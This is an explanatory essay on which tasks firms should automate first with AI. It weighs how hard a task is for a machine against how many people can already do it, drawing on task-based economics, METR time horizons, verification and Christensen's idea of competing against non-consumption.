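# Which Tasks Are Easiest to Automate: Machine Difficulty and Human Competition

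## Tasks, automation and the argument in outline

Automation means having a machine produce a result that a person would otherwise produce. Power looms automated much of weaving, calculators automated arithmetic, and software built on artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the drafting, programming and analysis that companies used to pay office staff to do. A company that builds or buys AI cannot automate everything at once, so it has to decide where to start. One approach is to consider how hard a task is for a machine and how many people can already do it. Under this approach, the best tasks to start with are easy for a machine and have few capable workers, while the worst are hard for a machine and easy for almost any adult. Economists who study work have supplied most of the ideas behind this approach, though it has no founding text.

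### Jobs and tasks

Those economists usually look at one task at a time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, uses the labour economist David Autor's definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Moving an object and performing a calculation are both tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, an average of about 18.5 tasks per occupation.

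Forecasts of automation vary considerably depending on whether researchers rate whole occupations or individual tasks. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations machines could take over entirely, extended the answers to the rest of the economy, and estimated that about half of US employment was at high risk. Later researchers rated the tasks within each occupation, and one such estimate, cited by Epoch AI, put 9% of jobs at high risk across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The two figures cover different countries, but most task-based studies also produced lower estimates, because few jobs consist only of tasks that a machine can do.

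Automating similar tasks in two jobs can also affect the workers very differently. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson follow American accounting clerks and inventory clerks from 1980 to 2018, when computers took over much of the routine work in both jobs. The accounting clerks were left mostly with problem-solving that takes training. Their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their real pay rose from about $13 to $18 an hour. The inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing, which more people could do, and their numbers nearly tripled while their pay fell. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the supply of people qualified for the remaining tasks. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because more productive clerks had already met the demand for bookkeeping.

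Some tasks are hard to separate from the rest of a job. Most professionals file their own travel expenses, for example, and find it hard to delegate this because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. Fitting AI into an existing organisation also costs money, so the economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, expects firms to invest more readily when they can automate a whole job than when they can automate one task within it.

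### Able, cheaper, profitable

People who say that AI "can do" a task may be making any of three separate claims: that it is able to do the task, that it does so at a lower cost than a person, or that somebody makes money from it.

Ability can only be judged against a required standard, meaning the quality, speed and reliability that the buyer of the result insists on. A model may do very well on examinations and still miss an ordinary employer's standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that led Epoch's index of model capabilities.

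The price of running a model is a poor guide to the cost of using it for a task. In 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a test made of assignments from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, report that professionals needed an average of 404 minutes, at a cost of $361, for each of 220 of these assignments. GPT-5, then a leading model, was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, counting only the model's own time and cost. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review its work, and graders preferred that work to the professional's in only 39% of cases. The paper's calculation assumes that the expert redoes the whole assignment in the other 61%. About 4 minutes of machine time, 109 minutes of review and 61% of 404 minutes add up to about 360 minutes, so the expert is 1.12 times as fast with the model as without it. The cost advantage falls from 474 times to 1.18 times. If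 the expert can try the model repeatedly before redoing the work, the speed and cost advantages rise to 1.39 and 1.63 times.

Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, but people still have to review their work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates that review time alone would have limited GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times even if it had never failed. OpenAI cited roughly 100 times when it announced the test. The calculation is harsh on GPT-5 in one respect, because a buyer with a lower standard would have redone less of its work. When experts re-examined the assignments GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

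A test like this leaves out other costs. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model a firm that compares the full cost of people and AI, including a share of the system's development cost and an allowance for the risk of errors, legal trouble and embarrassment. A machine that is cheap to run can still cost more overall than a person. Li and colleagues estimate how often this happens in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They looked at 420 tasks that such systems could in principle help with and found that individual firms would save money by automating work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for those tasks. Most of that saving comes from partial automation, where the machine does part of a task and a person does or corrects the rest. The share rises steeply if one system serves every firm in the economy, because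 its developers can then spread the cost of building it over many more users. These results come from a model of what would be worth automating, and nobody has yet observed firms stopping at 11%.

The strongest model may also cost more than the task is worth. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that for many tasks the results already do not justify the price of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model.

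A machine can save its users a lot of money but earn its makers little profit, because rivals copy it and the price falls. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations in the half-century after the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. He estimated that an innovator captures 7% of the gain in the first year, and that this share then falls by 20% a year. The share varies widely between industries. Makers of patented drugs may keep a large part of the gain, and weather forecasters almost none.

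### The task model

Economists' standard way of combining ability and cost is the task model. It originated in a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira, and *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) reviews its later development. In the model, production consists of tasks. A smartphone, for example, requires design, chip-making, assembly, quality control, marketing and much else. Firms assign each task to some kind of worker or to capital, which here means machines and software. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), firms compare unit costs and give the task to the cheaper input. If a worker earns a wage *w* per hour and produces *h* units per hour, each unit costs *w/h*. If a machine rents for *r* per hour and produces *m* units per hour, each unit costs *r/m*. The firm uses the machine when *r/m* is less than *w/h*.

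A firm may therefore keep a person even when a machine is more productive. Suppose a machine works twice as fast as a person but rents for three times the person's wage. Each unit from the machine then costs 50 percent more, so the firm keeps the person. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) makes the same argument about AI, concluding that people can remain employed even where AI is more productive at every task, because firms choose between them based on relative prices.

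The model leaves open which tasks will have cheap machines and expensive workers. In its simplest form, either a worker or a machine does every task, which leaves little room for work that nobody does now because the right people are too few or too expensive. The argument about where to deploy AI is an attempt to fill both gaps.

### The argument

The argument uses two quantities. Machine difficulty is the cost of making a machine do a task to the required standard with current technology. Human competition is the supply of people able and available to do the task to that standard, and the price at which they will do it.

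1. Deployment pays when the machine's full cost per acceptable result is below what the user would otherwise pay or put up with.
2. That cost rises with machine difficulty.
3. What the user would otherwise pay or put up with falls as more people can do the task.

Therefore the best targets combine low machine difficulty with little human competition.

"Pays" in premise 1 means that the user comes out ahead. Nordhaus studied the separate question of whether the seller also does. The full cost includes checking the results and redoing the bad ones, and the break-even point is where it equals the cost of the best human alternative. The words "put up with" cover work left undone. For example, someone who gets a hospital letter in a language they cannot read, late at night and with nobody to ask, does not pay a translator. They put up with not knowing what it says, so a machine translation only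 has to be better than not knowing.

Autor's comparison of air traffic controllers and crossing guards in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* illustrates premise 3. Both make quick decisions to prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller in the United States earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Controllers need years of training, while most states require no formal training for crossing guards. Most controllers could fill in as crossing guards, but hardly any crossing guards could do a controller's job.

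Autor and Thompson give a reason to doubt that the tasks most people can do are also easy for machines. Almost any adult can box light goods or greet customers with next to no training, yet these tasks are still at the edge of what machines can do. Difficulty for machines and scarcity of people who can do the task therefore need separate axes, which gives a grid of four cells. If the two went together, every task that is easy for machines would have many human competitors, and the argument would be of little use.

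| | Few capable people available | Many capable people available |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for a machine | Watching over someone who lives alone, in case of a fall | Checking the spelling of a letter |
| Hard for a machine | Rewiring an old house | Cleaning a house |

A smartwatch can detect a likely fall at any hour, and few families could find or afford a person to keep constant watch. Spelling is also easy for software, but so many people spell well that writers could usually manage without it. Rewiring an old house requires an electrician, whom Autor counts among the workers who combine set procedures with expert judgement, and no two old houses have their cables in the same places. Cleaning takes dexterity, eyesight and common sense. Conventional computers were no use for it, but it still pays badly because most able-bodied people can do it.

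A task's cell can change over time or from place to place. Spell-checking is on Autor's list of skills that once earned a premium, and a house cleaner may be easy to find in one town and hard to find in another. Other things being equal, the grid ranks the top left cell first and the bottom right cell last. It doesn't rank the other two, because their order depends on the actual sums of money. Automating a task in a low-ranked cell can still be profitable, since a tiny saving on each of a billion letters adds up to a large one.

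The assembly line belongs provisionally in the top row. Autor writes that before mass production, a blacksmith filed each part of a musket to fit that gun, so no part would fit another musket he made to the same design. Factories split such work into steps, many of them simple enough for machinery. The line belongs in the left column when it competes with artisans who apprenticed for years, but a robot that replaces an untrained line worker belongs in the right.

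Driving goes in the bottom right cell. Most adults in rich countries can drive, and a machine has to cope with whatever happens on the road to a very high standard of safety. Driving for hire used to be further to the left because taxi drivers had to know the streets and where to find passengers. That knowledge is no longer an expert skill, as Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* explains in an account of Autor's research, and more people can now do the work.

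These cases bear on different parts of the argument. Premise 1 is close to bookkeeping, and the doubt about it is mostly whether people count all the costs. The assembly line bears mainly on premise 2, because factories made work easier for machines by changing the work, which suggests that machine difficulty is partly a matter of choice. Driving bears on premise 3. Drivers are plentiful, so if robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, prove profitable anyway, the number of people who can do a task is a poor guide to what a machine can earn from it. Labour shortages test premise 3 more directly, since firms that cannot find workers should automate sooner than firms that can. Products built on language models, which are AI models trained on text, bear on the conclusion. Some help people who would otherwise have no help, and others do work that paid staff already do well. If the argument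 is right, the products without human competitors should have better prospects when both kinds of work are equally easy for the machine.

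## What makes a task hard for a machine

A task that is hard for people may be easy for a machine, and the reverse. Most people need several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, while a pocket calculator does it at once. Clearing the table after a family meal takes no training, but a robot would have to tell leftovers from a forgotten phone and pick up a wine glass without breaking it. Machine difficulty therefore needs its own measure, which here is the cost of automating the task. That cost depends on the required standard, so the same skill can be easy to automate for one buyer and hard for another. Software that sorts holiday photographs by the people in them can be wrong one time in twenty and still satisfy its owner. A police force that identifies suspects from photographs needs far greater accuracy, which makes its task harder to automate.

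### Moravec's and Polanyi's paradoxes

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Natural selection has been improving sight, balance and movement for a very long time, and people use most of these abilities without noticing how they work. He guessed that abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old. Human brains are not especially good at it, so a machine has less to match. On this account, skills that feel effortless should be hard to engineer, though some skills that feel hard may be hard to engineer too.

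Language does not fit the evolutionary explanation well. Four-year-olds talk without effort, but for decades computers could not. ELIZA, a program from 1966, mostly turned its users' statements into questions, and chatbots were still poor half a century later, as Frey and Osborne recall in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. Models trained on enormous amounts of text then became fluent within a few years. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further and denies that the paradox can predict which problems will be easy for AI; he thinks it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Few researchers study tasks that are trivial for both people and machines, so the tasks they discuss could look paradoxical even if there were no general rule.

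Even a rough tendency would help someone choose what to automate. Many tasks that almost anyone can do would be hard for machines, while many that few people can do would be feasible for them. Tasks would cluster in the top left and bottom right cells of the grid, where both criteria lead to the same choice.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described a different obstacle in 1966 when he observed that people know more than they can tell. Someone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't state the rule they used. Autor named this Polanyi's paradox in 2014 and used it to explain why computers had taken over some kinds of work and not others. A conventional program follows instructions that a programmer has to write down, which is feasible for calculating a payroll but not for recognizing a face.

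Machine learning overcame much of this problem because a learning system derives its own rules from examples. In 2012 a team at Google trained a neural network that could recognise cat videos on YouTube without being told what a cat was. Developers of autonomous vehicles could not write an instruction for every situation in city traffic, so they collected data on what human drivers did. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had learned the board game Go from large numbers of earlier games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. These systems still need examples, so tasks requiring knowledge that leaves no record remain hard to automate.

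### An index based on Moravec's paradox

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, used these ideas to score about 19,000 tasks from the O*NET database. Three AI models rated each task 0, 1 or 2 on four factors, where 2 meant most automatable. Schaal's instructions to the models included these examples:

| Factor | Example rated 0 | Example rated 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How much trained professionals differ in performance | Drawing blood (they differ little) | Devising trading algorithms (they differ a lot) |
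| Digital examples to learn from | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound (hardly any) | Debugging software (abundant) |
| Tacit knowledge required | Inspecting an event venue (a lot) | Typing paper forms into a spreadsheet (little) |
| Advantage of the human brain | Repairing household plumbing (large) | Writing software documentation (small) |

The first factor is a proxy for how far evolution has refined a skill. If natural selection has perfected a skill, nearly everyone should be about equally good at it, whereas ability should vary more in a recent skill such as mathematics.

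Schaal averaged the four ratings for each task and then averaged the task scores in each occupation, counting core tasks twice. Suppose an occupation has one core task rated 2, 2, 1 and 2, which averages 1.75, and one minor task that averages 0.5. Its score is (2 × 1.75 + 0.5) / 3, or about 1.33 out of 2.

Management, science and technical occupations scored as the most automatable, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Online merchants and logistics analysts were near the top, and riggers and power-line installers were near the bottom. Better-paid occupations generally scored higher. Tacit knowledge was the exception, because better-paid work needs more of it, which lowers the score. Schaal suggests that this may be why AI seems to threaten junior professionals more than senior ones, who have had years to learn things that aren't written down.

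High pay often reflects a shortage of qualified people, so we would expect the link with wages if the tasks that suit machines tend to have few human competitors. But the link is weak evidence for this, because Schaal told the models to treat large differences between professionals as a sign that a task is automatable. The index is therefore built on Moravec's paradox and can't confirm it. Its scores agree fairly well (a correlation of 0.72) with an earlier index of whether GPT-4 could halve the time a task takes, but AI models did much of the rating there too. Some of Schaal's ratings were also crude. Pharmacy technicians appear among the five most automatable occupations, probably because one of the models gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its title.

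### Variety, handling, data and tolerance for error

Most hard tasks are hard for several reasons at once, and one is the variety of situations they involve. A lift travels between fixed floors, while a taxi driver has to deal with roadworks, cyclists and police officers who wave traffic through a red light. Frey and Osborne observed when GPT-4 was new that companies were using autonomous vehicles mainly in harbours, mines and warehouses, where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine. Even a very strong system can fail in an unfamiliar situation. Some years after AlphaGo's victory, an amateur with help from a computer beat a leading Go program by using tactics that were not in the program's training.

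Physical handling can be hard even when the situation hardly varies. In *What's left for humans?*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that most physical tasks rely on fingers and opposable thumbs, which engineers have struggled to build into robots. A care worker who buttons an elderly man's shirt does much the same thing every morning, but has to feel when the cloth catches or his arm won't bend any further.

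Other tasks leave too little data to learn from. Programmers have posted huge quantities of code online, along with discussions of what was wrong with it, but estate agents who sell the most expensive houses post much less. Wei notes that the owners often don't advertise, and that sales depend on knowing the right people. Data can be scarce even for common activities. Frey and Osborne remark that there are few pictures online of people taking pictures.

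Buyers also differ in how much error they will tolerate. Amazon used AI to negotiate its smaller contracts, according to Frey and Osborne, but kept human account managers for leading brands such as Nestlé. The negotiations may be similar, but a mistake with Nestlé would cost far more, so a machine would have to meet a higher standard. Each further gain in accuracy also tends to cost more than the last.

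### Long chains of steps

A machine that rarely fails at any one step can still fail often at a task with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, failures are independent, and nobody corrects them, a task with *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

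To get 99% of 20-step tasks right, the machine would need a success rate of about 99.95% per step, or one failure in every 2,000 steps.

People make mistakes too, but they often notice and go back. Suppose a machine gets each step right 95% of the time, a check catches every failed step, and the machine gets one fresh attempt at it. The success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%, and the 20-step task succeeds 95% of the time. Checking and retrying helps more here than switching to a model that gets 99% of steps right. This is the best case, because real checks miss some errors and a model that has failed once may fail again in the same way.

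### Results that are hard to verify

Checking also matters in training. Much of AI's recent progress in programming and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This requires a way to score the attempts. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Ideally, everyone can agree which solutions are good, and a check takes seconds, works on many solutions at once and closely tracks their quality. It also helps if the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

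A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A new diet takes only a moment to propose, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Preparation can make a task easier to verify. For example, reading unfamiliar code for errors is tedious, but a programmer who has written thorough tests can check any new version quickly.

Wei supports the claim by pointing out that AI has solved most benchmarks, or standard tests. But tests that are hard to mark rarely become popular, as Wei acknowledges, so the benchmarks include few of the tasks on which the claim could fail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, recently tried two such tasks. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. It also asked models to grade philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot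 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both results fit Wei's claim, though two tasks are a small sample.

The economist Daron Acemoglu similarly distinguishes easy-to-learn tasks from hard-to-learn ones. Boiling an egg is easy to learn because the link between action and result is simple and anyone can see whether the egg is done. Diagnosing a persistent cough and choosing a treatment are hard to learn because the right decision depends on many details of the case and there is often no clear measure of success. A machine must therefore learn such tasks largely by imitating human experts, so Acemoglu expects smaller gains from AI in them.

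Wei's and Acemoglu's accounts differ on mathematics. Finding a proof may be complicated, but a computer can check one written in a suitable formal language. Wei's account therefore suggests that AI should do well at hard mathematics, while Acemoglu's gives less reason to expect it. So far, Wei's account looks better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists recent achievements that include formally verified progress, made with the help of AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

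### METR's time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, set out the method:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software. The average time of those who succeed (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very slow attempts) becomes the length of the task.
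2. AI models attempt the same tasks.
3. METR estimates how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which it reaches 50% is the model's time horizon.

A model with a five-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours, however long the model itself takes.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and by early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

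Growth in the horizon has also sped up. In METR's original study, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal now puts it at 3.6 months.

The recent figures are much less certain than the early ones. METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that most tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less, too short to test the newest models properly. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

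The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

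A success rate of 50% is also too low for most employers. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would shrink to about 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%. Real models may not follow this pattern exactly, but requiring a higher success rate always shortens the horizon.

The time horizon may be shorter still in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google have reported for work inside their own companies with what METR's measure would predict for models of similar general ability. At 80% success, the predictions are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than a benchmark. Some of the gap may instead come from converting general capability scores into predicted horizons,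 since METR did not measure those horizons directly.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models are also unreliable on some shorter tasks. *Humanity's First Exam*, which researchers at Google published in November 2026, consists of 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the test-taker sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

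Kelly and colleagues gave the exam to 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants of the same question. Some drop was inevitable, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

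The five models usually had the ability to answer but didn't succeed consistently. Each could solve every family of tasks when it needed only one success in four attempts. This inconsistency is a problem for a company that wants to leave a machine unattended, because a successful trial doesn't guarantee success the next time.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. Moravec would have expected trouble in roughly this area. But the scores probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

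### Whether difficulty changes too fast to guide investment

Premise 2 is that a machine's full cost rises with machine difficulty. A critic could accept this and still find it useless, because any measurement of difficulty may be out of date before an investment pays off.

Critics can point to several past forecasts that now look wrong. In 2013 Frey and Osborne rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as being at low risk of automation. Ten years later, language models were writing essays and code. In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne suggested that language models might already be close to the limit of what they could do, which also looks wrong now. Even people who follow the field closely fall behind. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than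 about 40 hours, the length of a working week. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. Indices of automation also date quickly. Schaal's scores are negatively correlated with three indices that predate modern language models, including Frey and Osborne's.

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year. If a company spent 18 months building software to split long assignments into pieces short enough for today's models, horizons would be 32 times as long by the time it finished, and much of the software might be unnecessary.

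The critic's best examples are mostly digital, however. Writing and programming leave plenty of data, and a computer can check much of the code. Other sources of difficulty have faded more slowly. Perception, which Moravec was writing about in 1988, still caused most of the errors on Google's exam in 2026. In 2013 Frey and Osborne expected people to keep manual work outside controlled settings, and ten years later they still saw Moravec's paradox as an obstacle to automating it. Reliability on real work also seems to improve more slowly than benchmark results. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

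Forecasters have been wrong about dates, and Frey and Osborne were also wrong about part of the order, since they expected creative and social work to resist automation. Errors in the order matter more to a company, because it mainly needs to know which tasks to automate first. A ranking by machine difficulty is therefore useful for a limited time, and that time is shorter for digital work than for physical work.

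For digital tasks, this favours projects that pay for themselves within months. It also favours spending on things that will still be useful with the next model, such as good tests and records of past work, over elaborate workarounds for the current model's weaknesses. In physical work, a company can make the opposite mistake of waiting for robots to improve as quickly as software has.

As fast progress makes more digital tasks easy for machines, machine difficulty becomes less useful to a company choosing which tasks to automate, and the number of people who can already do the work matters more.

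## What it means for people to compete with a machine

To measure the human competition for a task, a company has to answer five questions that are easy to run together:

1. How many people can do the task now?
2. How many others could learn it quickly?
3. How many are available where and when the buyer needs the result?
4. What do they charge?
5. How well do they do it?

Few people know how to work the till in a particular shop, but most adults could learn in a day, so the shop can easily find more cashiers. By contrast, London taxi drivers used to have to pass a test on the city's streets, and most studied for three or four years first, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain in *The Turing Transformation* (2023).

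The quality of people's work can vary a lot even within one office. Agrawal and his co-authors describe a software support centre where AI suggested what agents should tell customers. The newest and least productive agents improved substantially, while the best gained little or nothing. A machine that knows as much as a good agent is therefore useful to a beginner but may be useless to a skilled colleague.

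In the following cases, a company that only counted the people able to do the task would choose badly.

| | Reading a medicine label to a blind person at 3 a.m. | Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded | Checking ten million emails a day for spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able now | Almost every adult who reads the language | Very few people | Almost everyone who uses email |
| Able to learn quickly | Hardly anyone else | Few | Most other adults |
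| Available | Perhaps nobody | A few hobbyists | Far too few |
| Price | Nothing from a relative, a night's wages from a carer | Little, since they do it for fun | About 2 cents per email |
| Quality | High | High | Good until they get bored |

The human competition a machine faces depends partly on who is available to do the task. An app that reads labels aloud has plenty of competition at a family lunch, where others can read the label, but none in the middle of the night, when there is nobody to ask. A machine that solves a Rubik's Cube blindfolded has few human rivals at any hour because few people can do it, but hardly anybody would pay for it.

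Spam filtering is worth automating even though people can spot spam easily. At five seconds each, ten million emails would take about 14,000 hours to check, which is a day's work for more than 1,700 people. At $15 an hour, this would cost about $208,000 a day. A free email service could not afford that, so without software it would have to let the spam through.

A buyer chooses between a person and a machine based on their current availability, price and quality. A company that hopes to sell a machine for years should also consider how many people could learn the task, since some will if it pays well. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, new kinds of work tend to pay more than existing ones because they need expertise that few people have yet. That gives the seller of a machine an opportunity, but it may not last if people can learn the work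 in a few weeks.

### The best available human

In *The Best Available Human Standard*, an essay on One Useful Thing, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick proposed that AI is worth using if the best AI available at a particular time and place would do a better job than the best human who is actually able to help. He wrote the essay when GPT-4 was the leading model.

Mollick's main example is a person with an idea for a business. An experienced cofounder would help greatly, but such people are hard to find, and a clash of personalities can damage the company. He spent 20 minutes testing GPT-4 as a substitute. It suggested ten businesses and built a mock website for one, a tool for teachers. He then told it to play a high school teacher, and it raised objections that he found useful. He expected a good human mentor or cofounder to be better for those who had one.

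Coaching is similar. Regular debriefs improve a team's performance by up to 25%, according to a meta-analysis he cites, but many teams hold them rarely or only after something goes wrong. He and a colleague wrote instructions that let GPT-4 lead a debrief for teams without a coach.

Mollick admitted he had only "hints and intuitions" that AI met his standard in these cases. He didn't think the models of the time could teach, give medical care or provide therapy well or safely, although people often have no human available to do these things for them.

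Doing better than nobody can be difficult, because bad advice may leave someone worse off than no advice. Suppose good advice brings a benefit *G*, bad advice does harm *L*, and the machine is right with probability *p*. Following its advice beats having none when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If a wrong answer about a drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the machine has to be right more than 90% of the time. A bad business idea does little harm to someone who can recognise and drop it, so a mediocre adviser may be good enough.

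The standard also leaves out price and the option of waiting. A tax return question can usually wait until the accountant's office opens, so a machine that answers it at midnight has less of an advantage than one that reads the label on a painkiller then.

### Competing against non-consumption

The business scholar Clayton Christensen had earlier advised companies to look for customers among non-consumers, people who go without a product because they can't afford it, use it or get hold of it. He and Michael Horn apply the idea to education in *How Do We Transform Our Schools?*, a 2008 article in Education Next, and use the history of the transistor to explain it.

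Scientists at Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947. It was small and used little power, but it couldn't yet handle the power that large radios and televisions needed. RCA and other makers of vacuum tubes spent the equivalent of more than $1 billion trying to make it good enough for those products. Sony put it in a pocket radio in 1955 and sold the radio, despite its tinny sound and static, to teenagers who couldn't afford a large one and wanted to listen out of their parents' hearing. Sony used this business to improve the technology and brought out a portable television in 1959. By the late 1960s, transistors were good enough for large sets too, and the vacuum-tube companies went out of business.

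Sony and RCA had access to the same invention, but Sony's customers accepted a lower standard. A lack of competition can therefore make a task easier for a machine as well as more valuable to automate. This strengthens the argument for starting with such tasks, but it also means the grid's two axes aren't fully independent. The advantage is smaller where errors do serious harm, since someone without a doctor still needs the right dose.

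Anthony (2025), in *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth*, applies Christensen's reasoning to AI. He argues that ChatGPT grew quickly partly because of people in emerging markets with weak health and education systems, who compare it with having no help at all rather than with a skilled teacher or clinician.

People who go without a product still have habits and makeshift solutions that a new one has to displace. The Christensen Institute, a think tank that develops Clayton Christensen's ideas, calls non-consumption "a fierce competitor" and lists time, access, skill and money as the barriers to consumption. A machine has to remove whichever barrier is stopping people. A free tutoring app does little for a pupil who has no device, and a cheap legal assistant won't help someone who doesn't realise they have a legal problem.

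Christensen and Horn expected online courses to spread first where schools offered no alternative. In 2002–03, a third of American schools had no Advanced Placement courses, which are university-level classes for school pupils. Enrolments in the online versions sold by Apex Learning rose from 8,400 in 2003–04 to 30,200 three years later. Christensen and Horn projected from the growth of online learning generally that about half of all courses would be online by 2019.

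Thomas Arnett, a fellow of the institute, later explained in Education Next's *K-12 Schools Aren't Getting Disrupted* why online schools were not displacing ordinary ones. Every American child already had access to a school, and working parents valued schools partly because they look after children during the day, which software could not do. Online courses did compete well with textbooks, which schools buy only for teaching. Pupils in small schools without a physics course still had a school, so a company that mistook the need for a course for the need for a school would have misjudged its competition.

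### What job descriptions show about scarce expertise

Premise 3 depends on people charging more when few others can do their work. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Autor and Thompson's study of 303 American occupations, which include the accounting and inventory clerks. Nobody has counted how many people could do each task in an economy, so Autor and Thompson used the words in each task's official description to estimate how much expertise it requires.

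Specialists develop short words for things they often discuss, and outsiders rarely learn them. Two economists can say "elasticity" to each other at a conference, but if they met as strangers on a plane, they would explain the idea at greater length until they discovered that they were both economists. A description full of rare words from one field therefore probably describes expert work. For example, "luminance" is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color" in the texts that Autor and Thompson used.

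They scored the tasks in two government catalogues, from 1977 and 2018, and averaged the scores for each occupation. To find which tasks had disappeared, survived or appeared, they used a language model to match descriptions with similar meanings. File clerks, for instance, had stopped operating keypunch machines and started entering data into computers. They then compared the changes in expertise with changes in pay and employment between 1980 and 2018.

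When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18%. For scale, electricians' work requires 1.3 standard deviations more expertise than proofreaders' work. But a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a 5.1% fall in employment over a decade, relative to other occupations.

Autor and Thompson explain this pattern by the supply of qualified workers. If a machine takes over the expert part of a job, people who lacked that expertise can now apply. More people do the job, and the wage falls because the skill it once required is no longer scarce. If a machine takes over the easy part, workers spend more time on the hard part and earn more, but no more people are qualified to do it. In their formal model, removing an easy task disqualifies nobody, so employment falls only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter.

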